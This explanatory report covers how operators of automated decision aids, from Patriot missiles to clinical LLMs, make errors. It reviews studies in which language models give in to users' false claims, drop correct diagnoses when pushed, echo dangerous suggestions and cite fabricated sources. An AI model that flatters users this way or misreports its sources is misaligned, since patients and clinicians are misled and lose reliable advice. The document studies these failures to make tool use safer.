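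A wrong belief about what the automation is doing can be just as dangerous. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall at San Francisco airport, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) found that the pilot flying had unintentionally turned off automatic airspeed control and that the crew had not monitored the speed adequately. The airline said its pilots reasonably believed the automatic throttle would keep the plane fast enough, as GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) quotes the investigators as saying that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made such a "mode error" more likely. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to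 ready apparently made the same kind of error.

### Six things an operator needs

These accidents and the experiments described earlier suggest that an operator needs six competences besides knowing how to use the controls. A supervisor or colleague can look for the signs and ask the questions in the table during ordinary work.

| What the operator needs to know | Sign that it is missing | Question that tests it |
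|---|---|---|
| What the tool is for, and its limits | The operator uses it on unsuitable cases, or its behaviour comes as a surprise | What would you not use it for, and what will it do now if you do nothing? |
| Which cases it gets wrong, and how often | The operator gives every output the same weight, or knows only an overall accuracy figure | Out of ten alerts like this one, how many are false? |
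| What it cannot see | The operator treats missing information as evidence | What do you know about this case that the tool does not? |
| How to check an answer independently | The operator defends the answer by repeating the tool's explanation | If this answer were wrong, what would show you? |
| How to do the task without it | Work stops or gets much worse when the tool is down | What would you decide with the tool switched off? |
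| When to stop, escalate or override, with the authority and time to do so | The operator doubts the answer but goes along with it | Who can overrule it tonight, and how long would that take? |

#### Purpose and limits

An operator needs to know what a tool was designed for, because a tool that is sound for one purpose can be dangerous for another. Hawley learned from one of Patriot's engineers that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and misidentification is more likely. A hospital could make a similar mistake by using a classifier developed for screening healthy women to assess patients who already have a lump. Operators also need to know which mode the tool is in, as the F/A-18 and Asiana 214 cases show.

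#### Typical errors and how often they happen

How often a tool is wrong depends on what one counts. Two mistaken engagements among 41,000 friendly flights is about one in 20,000, which sounds excellent. But Patriot engaged only 11 targets, nine of them real missiles, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. In general, the share of alarms that are false is

*Hf* / (*Hf* + *Td*),

where *H* is the number of harmless cases, *f* the share of them that set off an alarm, *T* the number of real threats and *d* the share of threats detected. Here *Hf* is 2 and *Td* is 9. With 900 enemy missiles instead of nine and everything else the same, the false share would have been 2/902, or about 0.2%.

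The calculation is rough, partly because several batteries could observe the same aircraft many times, but it shows why an overall error rate is of little use to someone facing an alarm. The same arithmetic applies to screening mammograms, because most women screened have no cancer. Operators also need to know which cases tend to cause false alarms, such as a friendly aircraft descending with a broken transponder.

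#### What the tool cannot see

Patriot's computer treated a missing reply as evidence that an object was hostile, although a broken transponder would also prevent a reply. The crew could have questioned the classification if they had had better information about friendly flights, but they had no direct link to headquarters. In a hospital, a classifier that receives only an image has no information about last year's operation on the same breast, which may be in the radiologist's notes. Operators of an LLM also have to consider what information they have given it or left out, a separate skill covered in the next section.

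#### Independent checking

A check is independent if it can give a different result from the tool when the tool is wrong. The gauges in Skitka's flight experiment were independent because they stayed correct when the automated aid failed. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot trainees to query the system about its own classifications. Hawley counts this among the improvements, and querying may reveal a speed or altitude that does not fit the classification, but it cannot supply information that the system never had.

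Agreement between operator and tool can also be misleading. A person and a classifier can make the same mistake on a poor-quality scan, just as two people can. In *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, Health Education England, a training body for the National Health Service, warns clinicians against accepting AI output uncritically because it matches their intuition, or dismissing it just because it doesn't. The guidance suggests that clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's, so that any disagreement is obvious and they have to explain how they resolved it.

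#### Working without the tool

Operators who cannot do the task themselves have little basis for judging the tool's answer and cannot take over when it fails. The NTSB, as quoted by AirlineReporter, listed the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches among the factors contributing to the Asiana 214 crash. The crew was therefore weak in manual flying as well as mistaken about the automation.

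Some tasks are too fast or complex for anyone to do unaided. Hawley says that engaging ballistic missiles is one of them, which is why Patriot needs so much automation. Operators of such tools cannot take over the whole task, but they can learn to recognise when the tool should not run and to do the parts that people can manage, such as finding out whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

#### Stopping, escalating and overriding

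Operators can act on their doubts only if they have permission and time to do so. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This moved the decision to people with a better view of the airspace, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to wait for approval. In a hospital, a nurse may have time to question a risk score but no authority to change the treatment that follows from it.

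### What clinicians say they need

Developers often provide different information from what clinicians want. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it within their existing work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians' needs also depended on their role and setting, so the same information sheet will not suit every user.

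Operators still need performance figures, because they cannot decide how much weight to give an alarm without knowing how often such alarms are false. But a nurse who knows that a tool detects 90% of cases still does not know what to do when it flags a patient who looks well. A rule such as "call the doctor if the score is above seven" solves that problem and is easy to follow, but like the Patriot drills, it does not help when the score itself is wrong. Useful guidance would also specify which patients the score is unreliable for and what to check before acting on it.

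Mingels and Penders found that some of this knowledge came from clinicians' own experiments with the tools. Clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but said they had little legal or organisational support when the output was uncertain or wrong. This is a gap in the last of the six competences, and clinicians cannot fill it by learning more about the tool. The study included only eight clinicians from one country, so it cannot show how common these views are, but the complaint is specific enough for a hospital to check among its own staff.

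Researchers studied this question before LLMs were in common use. *Hello AI* (2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The study asked what doctors want to know when they first meet such a tool, starting from the view that accurate predictions alone are not enough for people to work well with AI. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, by Cai, Winter and colleagues, describes how writing introductory training materials for a similar tool changed a team's own understanding of what users required. Developers may therefore benefit from writing the user's guidance early, while they can still change the tool. In 2024, *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, by Lee, Choo and Thilarajah, still described a lack of understanding of how to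 introduce AI to users without a technical background.

Interviews can reveal only the needs people are aware of. In tests of Patriot software, Hawley found that evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires, although operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". A clinician who has never seen a tool fail is unlikely to ask for a list of its typical failures. Employers therefore need evidence of the errors people make with a tool, in addition to their requests.

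### Is this too much to ask of busy staff?

A nurse may use several AI tools in one shift, and junior doctors often move to a new department just as they are getting used to the old one. It seems unrealistic to expect all of them to know every tool's error rates, blind spots and settings. The Army's experience supports this. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley estimated that Patriot missile operators need several years of full-time work to become reasonably competent, and said the Army's personnel system rarely kept them in one job that long.

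Not everyone on a team needs the same depth of knowledge. Operators need to know whatever they would have to use before a colleague could answer a call for help. A local specialist, such as a radiographer or pharmacist with extra training and time for the job, can be responsible for the rest.

What a nurse must personally know about an alarm that predicts when patients will deteriorate could fit on one page. The page would cover what the alarm predicts, the two or three kinds of patient it most often gets wrong, the information it does not receive, one check to do at the bedside, and whom to call if the alarm doesn't match the patient's condition. The nurse would also need to recognise a deteriorating patient without the alarm. The specialist could track false alarms among the hospital's own patients, find out what each software update changed, investigate mistakes and keep the page up to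 date.

This division fails if everyone assumes the specialist is watching. The specialist will usually be asleep during the night shift, so the ward needs someone else to call and a safe course of action if nobody answers. The specialist also needs the authority to restrict or suspend the tool, or error reports will pile up without changing anything.

The nearest military equivalent to shared expertise has a mixed record. After 2003, the Army tested a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, because it no longer thought two people in a van could safely handle engagements alone. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors were still far too frequent in the test, though the crews had not met their training goals. The *Vincennes* also had a team of qualified sailors when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Sharing the work may give a team more information, but its members must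 still be able to interpret it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that after 35 years of work with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise highly automated weapons, because humans are so bad at the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge described. Dividing up the knowledge does not solve this problem. Where operators have neither the skill nor the time to catch an error, the organisation has to restrict what the tool may do, or not use it. The Army partly restricted Patriot with a setting called Weapon Safe, which, according to Armed Forces Journal, makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent before it fires. The setting also changed how crews used the system, so they needed more training.

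## How does managing the conditions of reasoning differ from checking answers?

An operator can make an AI decision-support tool safer by checking its answers or by managing the conditions of its reasoning. Checking answers means accepting, correcting or rejecting what the tool produces, as when a nurse rejects an implausible drug dose. Managing conditions means controlling the tool's inputs and state before it answers: the data, the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, the documents it draws on, its settings and its software version. A nurse does this by entering today's kidney results before asking about the dose.

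Most of the experiments described so far tested only checking. In the mammography experiment, for example, the researchers had chosen each suggested category in advance, so the radiologists who saw it could not improve it.

David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), criticised AI systems that leave people with a poor version of both jobs. He described a hypothetical computer consultant whose designers had worked mainly on making its solutions "usually" correct. The user enters data when prompted, then accepts or overrides the machine's solution. Woods said such designs "use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment". The user gathers data and filters out bad solutions, but has little part in the reasoning in between.

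Woods doubted that people could filter a machine's solutions well. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject what the machine offers, and so may end up rejecting everything or never daring to override it. In 1985, researchers knew very little about how much expertise a person needs to recognise a wrong solution, or how anyone would keep that expertise while a machine did the work. Woods wanted designers to treat the person and the machine as one system and to judge how well they perform together.

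Gathering data is harder in a chat with an LLM than in Woods's example, because the user has to decide what to mention instead of answering questions the machine selected.

### Why conditions matter more for LLMs

Before an LLM generates an answer, the software around it assembles one long text. This usually contains instructions from the supplier or employer that the user cannot see, the conversation so far, any documents the software has fetched, and the user's new message. The model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given all of this text. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. (Strictly, the units are often fragments of words.) If *x* is the supplied text and the answer consists of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of that answer is

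P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The supplied text *x* appears in every term, so a change anywhere in it can affect every word of the answer. The formula does not separate true statements from false ones, or this patient's results from the last patient's. Training can teach a model to discount irrelevant or doubtful text, but some models do this better than others. The model's earlier mistakes also become part of *x* for the next answer.

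The same process produces correct grammar and confident medical language whether or not *x* is sound, so an answer based on bad input can still read well. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on cases that released evidence in rounds. The models' written reasoning passed the threshold for high quality in 91% of evaluations, but their average accuracy was 56.3%. Reasoning quality correlated moderately with accuracy (0.56).

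Citations are not a reliable sign that an answer is right either. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, Dhaimade and Henderson (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to cite sources for their answers to a dental specialty exam. Many of the citations were fabricated or unrelated to the claim, and whether a citation was valid had no relation to whether the answer was right.

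Classifiers also depend on conditions, but on fewer of them, and people other than the operator usually set them. Image quality is the easiest condition for an operator to judge, because a radiologist looks at the same scan the software analyzes and can see if it is blurred. It is harder to notice that a patient differs from the people in the training data. A classifier trained on adults will still return a score for a child, in the same format as any other score.

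Alert thresholds can be just as hard to notice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospital patients are deteriorating. At a strict threshold, an alarm goes off for 14 of those 20 and for 20 of the other 980, so 59% of alarms are false. At a looser threshold, it goes off for 18 of the 20 and for 98 of the others, so 84% are false. The nurse sees the same alarm on the screen in both cases, but it is less likely to be correct at the looser threshold. Woods reported that the evidence from an automated detector quickly loses value if the detector is biased for or against an event, even if it is good at telling events apart. Whoever changes the threshold therefore needs to tell the people who respond to the alarms.

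### The operator's own opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user's stated view. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured it with 500 medical questions, five models and 1.2 million trials. In half of the trials, a simulated user included a false claim with the question, and the models adopted the claim 2.53% of the time. In the other half, the model answered first and the user then contradicted it. The models changed 6.99% of their correct answers to the false claim.

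The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the second covers only cases where the model had first been right. SycEval, an earlier benchmark that used the same questions, found more sycophancy when the false claim came with the question. It is therefore unclear which situation is worse.

Models also abandoned a correct answer more often when the simulated user claimed medical training, in 9.01% of trials for a physician and 8.15% for a medical student, compared with 5.05% for a lay person. Models agreed with students almost as often as with physicians, although students are more likely to be wrong. The rate was 8.69% when the user simply contradicted the model and 5.67% when the user cited several invented sources.

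An operator can also influence a model without arguing, just by mentioning a first guess. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the clinician's list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis. Another left that diagnosis out and suggested steps that an inexperienced clinician might take.

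The models' answers included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's list than with the case alone, and 5.4 points less often with the inexperienced clinician's list. Some of the gain probably came from copying, since the expert had already supplied the answer. The loss from the inexperienced clinician's list ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to nothing measurable for Gemini 3 Pro. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%.

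These results point to a further disadvantage of inexperience. Novices are generally worse at rejecting wrong advice, and a novice who shares a poor first guess with an LLM may also get worse advice than an expert would about the same patient.

A model that copies its user can also give false reassurance. Suppose a doctor choosing between two diagnoses is right 70% of the time, a model working separately is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree and are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases, and agree and are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. When they agree, the doctor is therefore right 56/62, or about 90%, of the time. Now suppose the doctor types in her diagnosis first, and the model repeats it half of the time regardless of the facts. They agree and are right in 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 63% of cases, and agree and are wrong in 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 18%. When they agree,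 the doctor is now right only 63/81, or about 78%, of the time. She cannot tell from the answer which of these situations she is in.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, call this kind of misleading agreement "false confirmation". They propose showing users how uncertain each claim is and where it conflicts with other evidence, and adding a control loop that detects when a model's reasoning has become unstable. The paper does not test this framework experimentally, and it describes the loop's warning signs as hypothesised.

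Sharing an opinion can help when the opinion is right. In one test in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), a simulated doctor diagnosed a simulated patient. A hint naming the correct category of disease raised accuracy from 32% to 76%. But an operator who needs advice usually does not know whether her hint is right.

### Wording and irrelevant details

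Text that adds no medical information can still change an answer. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers added either a repetition of evidence already in the case or clinically irrelevant text. The model's next response about the diagnosis differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Some differences may be harmless, but a doctor who saw only one version would not know that the answer depended on the added text.

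Irrelevant health information can also make answers less accurate. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added distracting statements to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some statements mentioned an unrelated health condition, and others used a medical word in a non-medical sense. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. Notes drafted by software from a recorded consultation may contain many such statements.

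A label can influence a model's judgement as well. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) asked LLMs to assess plans for defending computer networks. When they relabelled a poor plan "optimal", the models rated it much more highly, sometimes above strong plans. A security analyst who pastes in a supplier's "recommended configuration" and asks for an opinion may get an answer that repeats the supplier's view.

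Leading questions have a similar effect. Physicians who reviewed answers for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a patient asked about an assumed diagnosis, such as lymphoma, models discussed it without first asking about other symptoms. Even when a model corrected a false assumption, the correction could be hard to find. In three of the ten corrected GPT-5 answers that the reviewers examined, the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

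### Long conversations

People rarely put everything into their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split instructions from standard tests into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. The 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at the start and 65% when they received it in pieces. Performance fell even in conversations of two messages. Models that made a wrong assumption early tended not to recover after the missing facts arrived.

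Misleading clinical evidence also had a lasting effect in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. It lowered the models' final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points, and they still gave the wrong diagnosis extra weight after receiving all of the original evidence.

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps suggesting alternatives. They first offered 17 models the right answer and one wrong answer to multiple-choice medical questions. They then introduced the other wrong answers one by one, each time asking the model whether to keep its answer or switch. A single switch counted as failure. On one set of exam questions, average accuracy was 57.4% with all the options shown together and 41.0% at the end of the conversation.

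Small risks add up over such a conversation. If a model has a 5% chance of abandoning a correct answer each time the user suggests a wrong one, it will still give the correct answer 81% of the time after four suggestions (0.95⁴) and 60% of the time after ten. An anxious doctor who goes through every alternative with the model may unintentionally lead it to drop a correct answer.

Length alone does not seem to be the problem. When Dhaimade and Henderson gave GPT-5 all 331 questions of the dental exam at once, accuracy declined slightly towards the end. When they asked the questions one at a time in one long conversation, there was no significant decline. Unlike the pieces of a medical case, though, exam questions do not depend on each other, and in Guo and colleagues' experiment the user was also pushing for a different answer.

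Answers about one patient can also affect answers about the next. In a small pilot for *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis*, researchers showed each model images of many skin lesions in one chat. After about 10 to 12 in a row with the same diagnosis, Gemini tended to repeat that diagnosis for the next lesion. ChatGPT and Claude showed no clear tendency to do so. The researchers decided to restart every chat after five lesions.

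### A trial with members of the public

Simulated users supply only the facts that researchers give them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when real people have to decide what to say. Their randomised study involved 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, each with important and irrelevant details, and agreed on the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

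Participants imagined they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The models did very well when they received the full scenario directly, but people who used them did not.

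| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without an LLM as for LLM users. All four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. LLM users chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

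The middle row of the table allows a comparison of the two jobs. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had all the facts and in about 69% when participants supplied the facts. This loss of 26 percentage points occurred before participants had a useful answer to check. Participants then lost at least 34 more points by leaving out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out good suggestions. Better input could have prevented much of the first loss, but not the second.

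Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the possible answers. The models also made errors. In two conversations, they focused on an unimportant term in the user's message, and in two others, they added wrong suggestions to correct ones after the user gave more details.

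Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed on the surface of the brain, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. The advice to that person was to seek emergency care, and the advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room. Someone with no medical training would have had little reason to question the second answer.

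The study is limited evidence about professional operators. Its participants were lay people who were not actually ill, whereas a nurse would know that a sudden headache matters. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Tests without real people did not predict the study's results. The models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them, and when the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, 60.7% of final answers included relevant conditions.

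Physicians with access to GPT-4 also did worse than the model alone in the trial in Sánchez's review, but it is unclear whether doctors fail for the same reasons as the public.

### One patient entered four ways

An invented case shows which faults an operator can find by reading the answer. A 76-year-old man on a hospital ward has been tired and dizzy for three days. His pulse is very slow at 42, his blood pressure is low, and his potassium is normal. He takes bisoprolol for an irregular heartbeat, and last week a clinic added diltiazem. Both drugs slow the heart, and together they can slow it dangerously. A night nurse asks an LLM for advice. The answers below are also invented, but plausible.

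| What the nurse enters | What the LLM might answer | Where the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts, then "What could explain this, and what should I check first?" | The two drugs together may be slowing his heart. Record an ECG and call a doctor urgently. | No fault |
| All the facts, then "This is dehydration, isn't it?" | Dehydration fits his dizziness and low blood pressure. Give fluids. His medicines may also contribute. | In the answer and the input |
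| The open question, but no mention of diltiazem | His bisoprolol dose may be too high, or he may have an age-related heart rhythm problem. Record an ECG and ask a doctor about reducing the dose. | Only in the input |
| All the facts and the open question, in a chat that still contains a patient with kidney failure and very high potassium | High potassium may be slowing his heart. Treat it urgently. | Sometimes in the answer, always in the earlier conversation |

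The leading question produces a mistake that a knowledgeable nurse could catch, because dehydration usually makes the pulse faster. A novice would be more likely to give the fluids.

Leaving out the diltiazem is harder to catch. The whole answer is reasonable for the patient the nurse described, so even a heart specialist reading it would find nothing wrong. The doctor might reduce the bisoprolol and leave the man on diltiazem. A good model might ask whether he takes anything else, but otherwise the nurse can find the fault only by comparing what she typed with his medication chart.

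If the answer quotes the other patient's potassium level, the nurse can see that it isn't this man's. If it only mentions "high potassium", she would have to remember his result or look it up to notice the mistake. Treatment to lower a normal potassium level could be dangerous.

### Who should control the conditions?

Operators can't manage conditions that are hidden from them. Lopez and colleagues found that the inexperienced clinician's list lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 percentage points with its reasoning setting turned off and by 1.7 to 4.4 points on higher settings. The hospital or supplier may choose that setting, and the doctor may not know what it is. Hidden instructions also affect the answers. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in them, adoption of a false claim that came with the question fell from 3.73% to 1.34%. When the false claim came after a correct first answer,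 adoption fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%. Employers therefore have to manage settings and hidden instructions, and tell operators when a change affects the answers.

Operators probably don't need to worry that a tool will change from day to day. *Performance of five free large language models in dental trauma* collected 18,000 responses over 30 days and found very little daily variation. However, this does not show what will happen when the supplier replaces the model.

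Newer models may also need less careful handling. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B adopted false claims less than 1% of the time in both of Ping and colleagues' set-ups. In Guo and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 to 2.5 points of accuracy, while GPT-4o lost 5.5 to 16.8.

But GPT-5.2 did much worse when the researchers removed the right answer, so that the correct response was "none of the above". Depending on the set of questions, it kept to that response until the end in only 49% to 70% of cases, compared with 76% to 90% when the right answer was an option. Guo and colleagues report falls of 21 to 35 points in this test, but the starting figures in their table match the models' accuracy on the ordinary questions, so the falls may partly reflect how hard it is to reject every option. In practice, a doctor who keeps naming diagnoses when the evidence supports none of them may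 eventually get the model to accept one.

*When conviction outpaces evidence* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. In the summer of 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Doubao on 24 invented cases of adults who thought they might have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The user gradually supplied relevant clinical facts in one version of each case, and only became more certain of having ADHD in the other. The models were more likely to express unjustified certainty when the user grew more certain than when the user supplied more evidence. By the end, the versions with growing certainty had also mentioned ADHD about six times as often, so repetition may explain part of the effect.

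A model that resists its user can also reject correct arguments. Lopez and colleagues argued with the models after their first diagnosis. With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a wrong argument 93.8% of the time, up from 54.3%. However, it accepted a correct argument against its own wrong diagnosis only 26.3% of the time, down from 86.4%. Resistance also doesn't help when the model never received a relevant fact. The model can prompt the user for the missing drug, but it cannot otherwise take the drug into account.

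Designers can reduce the burden on operators. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), further training recovered 75% to 100% of the performance that models lost when an instruction arrived in pieces. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this loss to a breakdown between user and model, not to a lack of ability, and reports a method that reduces it substantially. Software could also do some of the operator's work, for example with a form that requires a full medication list.

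Outdated data is a particular problem in a nuclear control room. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, points out that an LLM answers from a snapshot of the plant. An alarm may go off while the LLM is generating its answer, so advice that suited the snapshot may be unsafe by the time the operator reads it. He proposes timestamping all data, cancelling answers that new events have made outdated, and warning operators when an answer relies on old readings. He does not report an experiment testing these measures. The same precautions would make sense on a hospital ward where blood results change overnight.

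The evidence supports sharing the work between operators and the organisations that supply and use the tools. Employers and suppliers should control settings, versions and hidden instructions, and designers should make omissions harder. But the operator is still most likely to know recent details, such as that a patient started a new drug last week.

### A routine for one consultation

Some steps in the following routine have experimental support and others are common sense. None of the experiments described here tested the routine as a whole.

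Before asking the model, the operator should open a new chat for each patient and check that the data are current. She should also write down her own opinion, as Health Education England suggests, but outside the chat so that it does not influence the model's answer. Lopez and colleagues likewise recommend getting the model's view first if it tends to agree with its users. The first message should give the whole case, including all medicines and the timing of symptoms, and end with an open question.

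She should answer any questions the model asks and avoid pressing it to agree. If she finds she left something out, starting again with the complete case is safer than adding a correction, because models often failed to recover from early mistakes. If she has to share a guess, she should say she is unsure of it. When Lopez and colleagues added such a statement to the inexperienced clinician's list, the three models they tested included the right diagnosis about as often as without the list, or more often. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

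Afterwards, she should check what she entered against the patient's record for missing or wrong facts before she judges the answer. Then she can check the answer against evidence that did not come from the model. If she acts on it, she should save her question with the answer, because a colleague who later investigates a mistake may find nothing wrong with the answer alone. If an emergency leaves no time to enter the whole case, she should treat the answer as advice about an incomplete description of the patient.

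## Does training make operators safer?

An operator could learn a routine for consulting an LLM in an afternoon, but it is much harder to show that this training makes anyone safer. In experiments, some training has helped people use AI tools better, usually by a modest amount and on tasks similar to those they had practised. Other training had no effect, or led people to reject good advice as well as bad. The best-known trials with doctors don't show whether training helps, because they randomised access to a model or the quality of its advice rather than training.

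### Three trials with doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial from Sánchez's review in which access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians. The trial took place in late 2023 with 50 US physicians, 24 of them residents. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked all these answers without knowing which physicians had used GPT-4.

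In one trial, half of the physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, but they received no training in writing prompts. The estimated benefit of access was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a moderate gain.

GPT-4 did much better alone, but the researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts, using published advice on prompting. Goh and colleagues therefore suggested that training in prompting might help physicians get more out of the model, or that organisations could build ready-made prompts into their software. Their data only weakly suggest that practice helps. Physicians who already used LLMs more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points from access, while the others lost half a point. The confidence interval for the frequent users ran from −7 to 16, so their apparent gain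 could easily be due to chance.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Pakistani university LUMS, and colleagues then ran a similar trial with doctors who had already taken a course. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed the trial between December 2024 and May 2025. Veeva's registry entry, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, lists as a condition of entry at least 10 hours of instruction, including hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers. Doctors who could use GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after statistical adjustment. The model alone still scored 11.5 points more than the doctors who used it.

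A second Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. All of them could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the recommendations. Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases.

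| | US trial | First Pakistani trial | Second Pakistani trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 | 58 | 44 |
| Training in LLMs | None provided | At least 10 hours, for everyone | 20 hours, for everyone |
| What the researchers randomised | Access to GPT-4 | Access to GPT-4o | Errors in GPT-4o's advice |
| Scores | 76% with access, 74% without | 71.4% with access, 42.6% without | 84.9% without errors, 73.3% with errors in half the cases |

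The averages in the second Pakistani trial understate the harm done by wrong recommendations, because both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the differences in the three cases with errors would be twice the average. The adjusted difference in the overall score would rise from 14.0 points to 28, and the one in first-choice diagnoses from 18.3 points to about 37. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger still.

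### Why these trials do not measure training

Everyone in the two Pakistani trials had taken a course, so neither trial can show what the course achieved. To measure how training changes the benefit of a model, researchers would need four groups of similar doctors: trained and untrained, with and without the model. If *T* stands for the average score of trained doctors and *U* for that of untrained doctors, the effect is

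(*T* with model − *T* without model) − (*U* with model − *U* without model).

The first Pakistani trial supplies the first bracket, 27.5 points. Using the US trial's 2 points as the second bracket would attribute the remaining 25.5 points to training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* draws a cautious version of this conclusion, saying that other recent work suggests stronger benefits may occur when LLM support comes with AI-literacy training. The subtraction is valid only if the two trials would have produced the same gain without training, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

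Without an LLM, the US physicians scored 74% and the Pakistani physicians 42.6%, so the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve. The countries, time limits and models (GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o) also differed.

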